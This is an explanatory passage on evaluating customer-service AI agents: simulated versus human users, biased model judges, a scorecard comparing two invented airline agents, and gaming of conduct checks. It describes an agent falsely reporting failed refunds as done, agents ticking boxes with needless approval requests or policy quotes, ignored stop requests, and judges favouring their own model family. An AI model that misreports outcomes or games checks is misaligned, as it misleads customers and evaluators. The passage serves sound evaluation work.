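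*Lost in Simulation* found that an agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. The same agent's success rate on the same retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. People then did 18 of the tasks, chosen so that simulated success averaged 50%. Average success with US participants was close to that, at 45.2%, but the differences were larger within groups of tasks. With people, tasks that had always failed with the simulated user succeeded 31% of the time, and tasks that had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user succeeded only 39% of the time.

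Across levels of difficulty, the average gap between simulated and human success was 15.1 percentage points. Some of this gap is probably due to chance, because the researchers sorted tasks by the results of only five simulated runs. Tasks that the agent failed in all five runs would tend to have a slightly higher success rate in further runs, even with the same simulated user.

The gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% compared with 50.6%). A company that tested only with simulated users would probably miss these differences and might also fix the wrong problems. The researchers blamed the agent alone for 49% of failures with simulated users but only 24% of those with people, who more often misunderstood the task or did only part of it.

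Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *SimulatorArena*, based on 909 conversations about maths problems and writing. They gave simulated users profiles of real people, covering traits such as message length and feedback style. The correlation between simulated and human ratings of the assistants rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. The simulations cost less than 3% as much as using people.

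These correlations are for averages over groups of conversations, such as all those with one assistant at one level of difficulty, so they don't show that a simulated user can predict one person's rating. Dou and colleagues also drew each profile from the conversation the simulated user was meant to reproduce. A profile that described someone as struggling with a concept may have hinted at how well the tutoring went. This may be one reason profiles helped here, while in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, a general instruction to act more like a real person lowered GPT-5 mini's overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

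Model judges have related problems. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the 451 participants, it was slightly stricter than they were about whether the task had succeeded but rated the experience much higher. On a three-point question about how humanlike the agent was, its average rating was 1.11 points higher than theirs. Judges can also favour models from their own family. Bodhwani and colleagues compared scores from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found that the Claude judge favoured Claude agents over others by 0.75 points out of 7.

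Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. When Bodhwani and colleagues averaged four, the result was wrong on 27 of 87 pairs of similar agents (31%), as often as the best single judge, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Declining to rank agents whose scores were too close cut the error rate to 14.8%, but left more than half of these pairs unranked. *AutoSim* (2026) found that simulated satisfaction scores put about 83% of pairs of search systems in the same order as an expert ranking. For the six most similar systems, the figure was about 67% in one year's data and 93% in the next.

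A simulated user is therefore more useful for creating a situation than for judging it. It can object to a charge or ask an agent to stop, and the log will record what the agent did, but a company has to ask real people how they feel. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

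### A scorecard for two agents

Suppose an airline has to choose between two agents, P and Q. It fixes minimum standards before seeing any results, then measures success, conduct and satisfaction separately. To compare false reports fairly, it makes the refund tool fail in 300 test conversations with each agent. Otherwise, the agent that failed less often would have fewer chances to lie about it. All the numbers are invented:

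| | Minimum standard | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Success** | | | |
| Tasks completed, according to the record | At least 80% | 91% | 84% |
| **Conduct** | | | |
| False reports when the refund tool fails | At most 5% | 18% (54 of 300) | 2% (6 of 300) |
| Requests to stop that it ignored | At most 1% | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Needless questions per conversation | At most 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
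| Requests for a person that reached one | At least 95% | 97% | 98% |
| **Satisfaction (1 to 5, random sample)** | | | |
| When the chat ends | None | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| After seeing the verified outcome | At least 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

Agent P completes more tasks than Agent Q and gets better ratings when the chat ends. But Agent Q meets every standard, while Agent P fails the one for false reports. The airline shouldn't release Agent P until the developer fixes this.

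A weighted sum could hide P's fault. Suppose the airline converts the first rating to a scale from 0 to 100, which gives P 85 and Q 75, and measures conduct by the share of honest reports, which is 82% for P and 98% for Q. With weights of 50% for success, 20% for conduct and 30% for satisfaction, P scores 87.4 and Q scores 84.1, because P's pleasant manner and higher success rate make up for misleading 18% of the customers whose refunds fail. If the weights are instead 30%, 50% and 20%, Q leads by 89.2 to 85.3. Zhou and colleagues combine their three scores for simulated users but also report each one separately.

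Minimum standards have drawbacks too. Q fails 16% of tasks and P only 9%, so some customers would be better off with P despite its false reports. The airline has to defend its view that customers should be able to rely on what the agent tells them, even if a few more requests fail as a result. If both agents met every standard, the scorecard wouldn't show which was better, and someone would have to decide whether completing seven more tasks in every hundred mattered more than, say, asking fewer needless questions.

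The number of tests also matters. Six false reports in 300 give a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%, so Q probably meets the 5% standard, but this result would not be enough to show that it met a 2% standard. For stop requests, even with no violations in 100 tests, the true violation rate could plausibly be 3%. It takes about 300 tests without a violation to rule out rates much above 1%.

### When an agent only ticks the boxes

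Conduct checks can lead an agent to do what they look for without helping anyone. It might quote the whole refund policy to pass a check for explanation, ask for approval before every trivial step, or offer a transfer to a human in every message. Staff who follow a script do similar things.

An evaluator can make a measure harder to game by adding cases in which the behaviour it rewards would be a mistake. Alongside payments that need approval, the test can include steps the customer has already approved, and count any further request for approval as needless effort. The evaluator can also test an explanation by asking customers what they understood from it. If the agent refused a refund because of a rule about ticket types, the customer should be able to name the rule and say whether she can appeal. Quoting the policy at length would probably lower the agent's score on this test.

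The risk of gaming is greatest when a check looks for a sign of good treatment, such as an apology or the word "because", and much smaller when it measures the treatment itself. Even if an agent's only reason for admitting that a refund failed is that its developer tests for false reports, the customer still knows that she has to ask for her money again.
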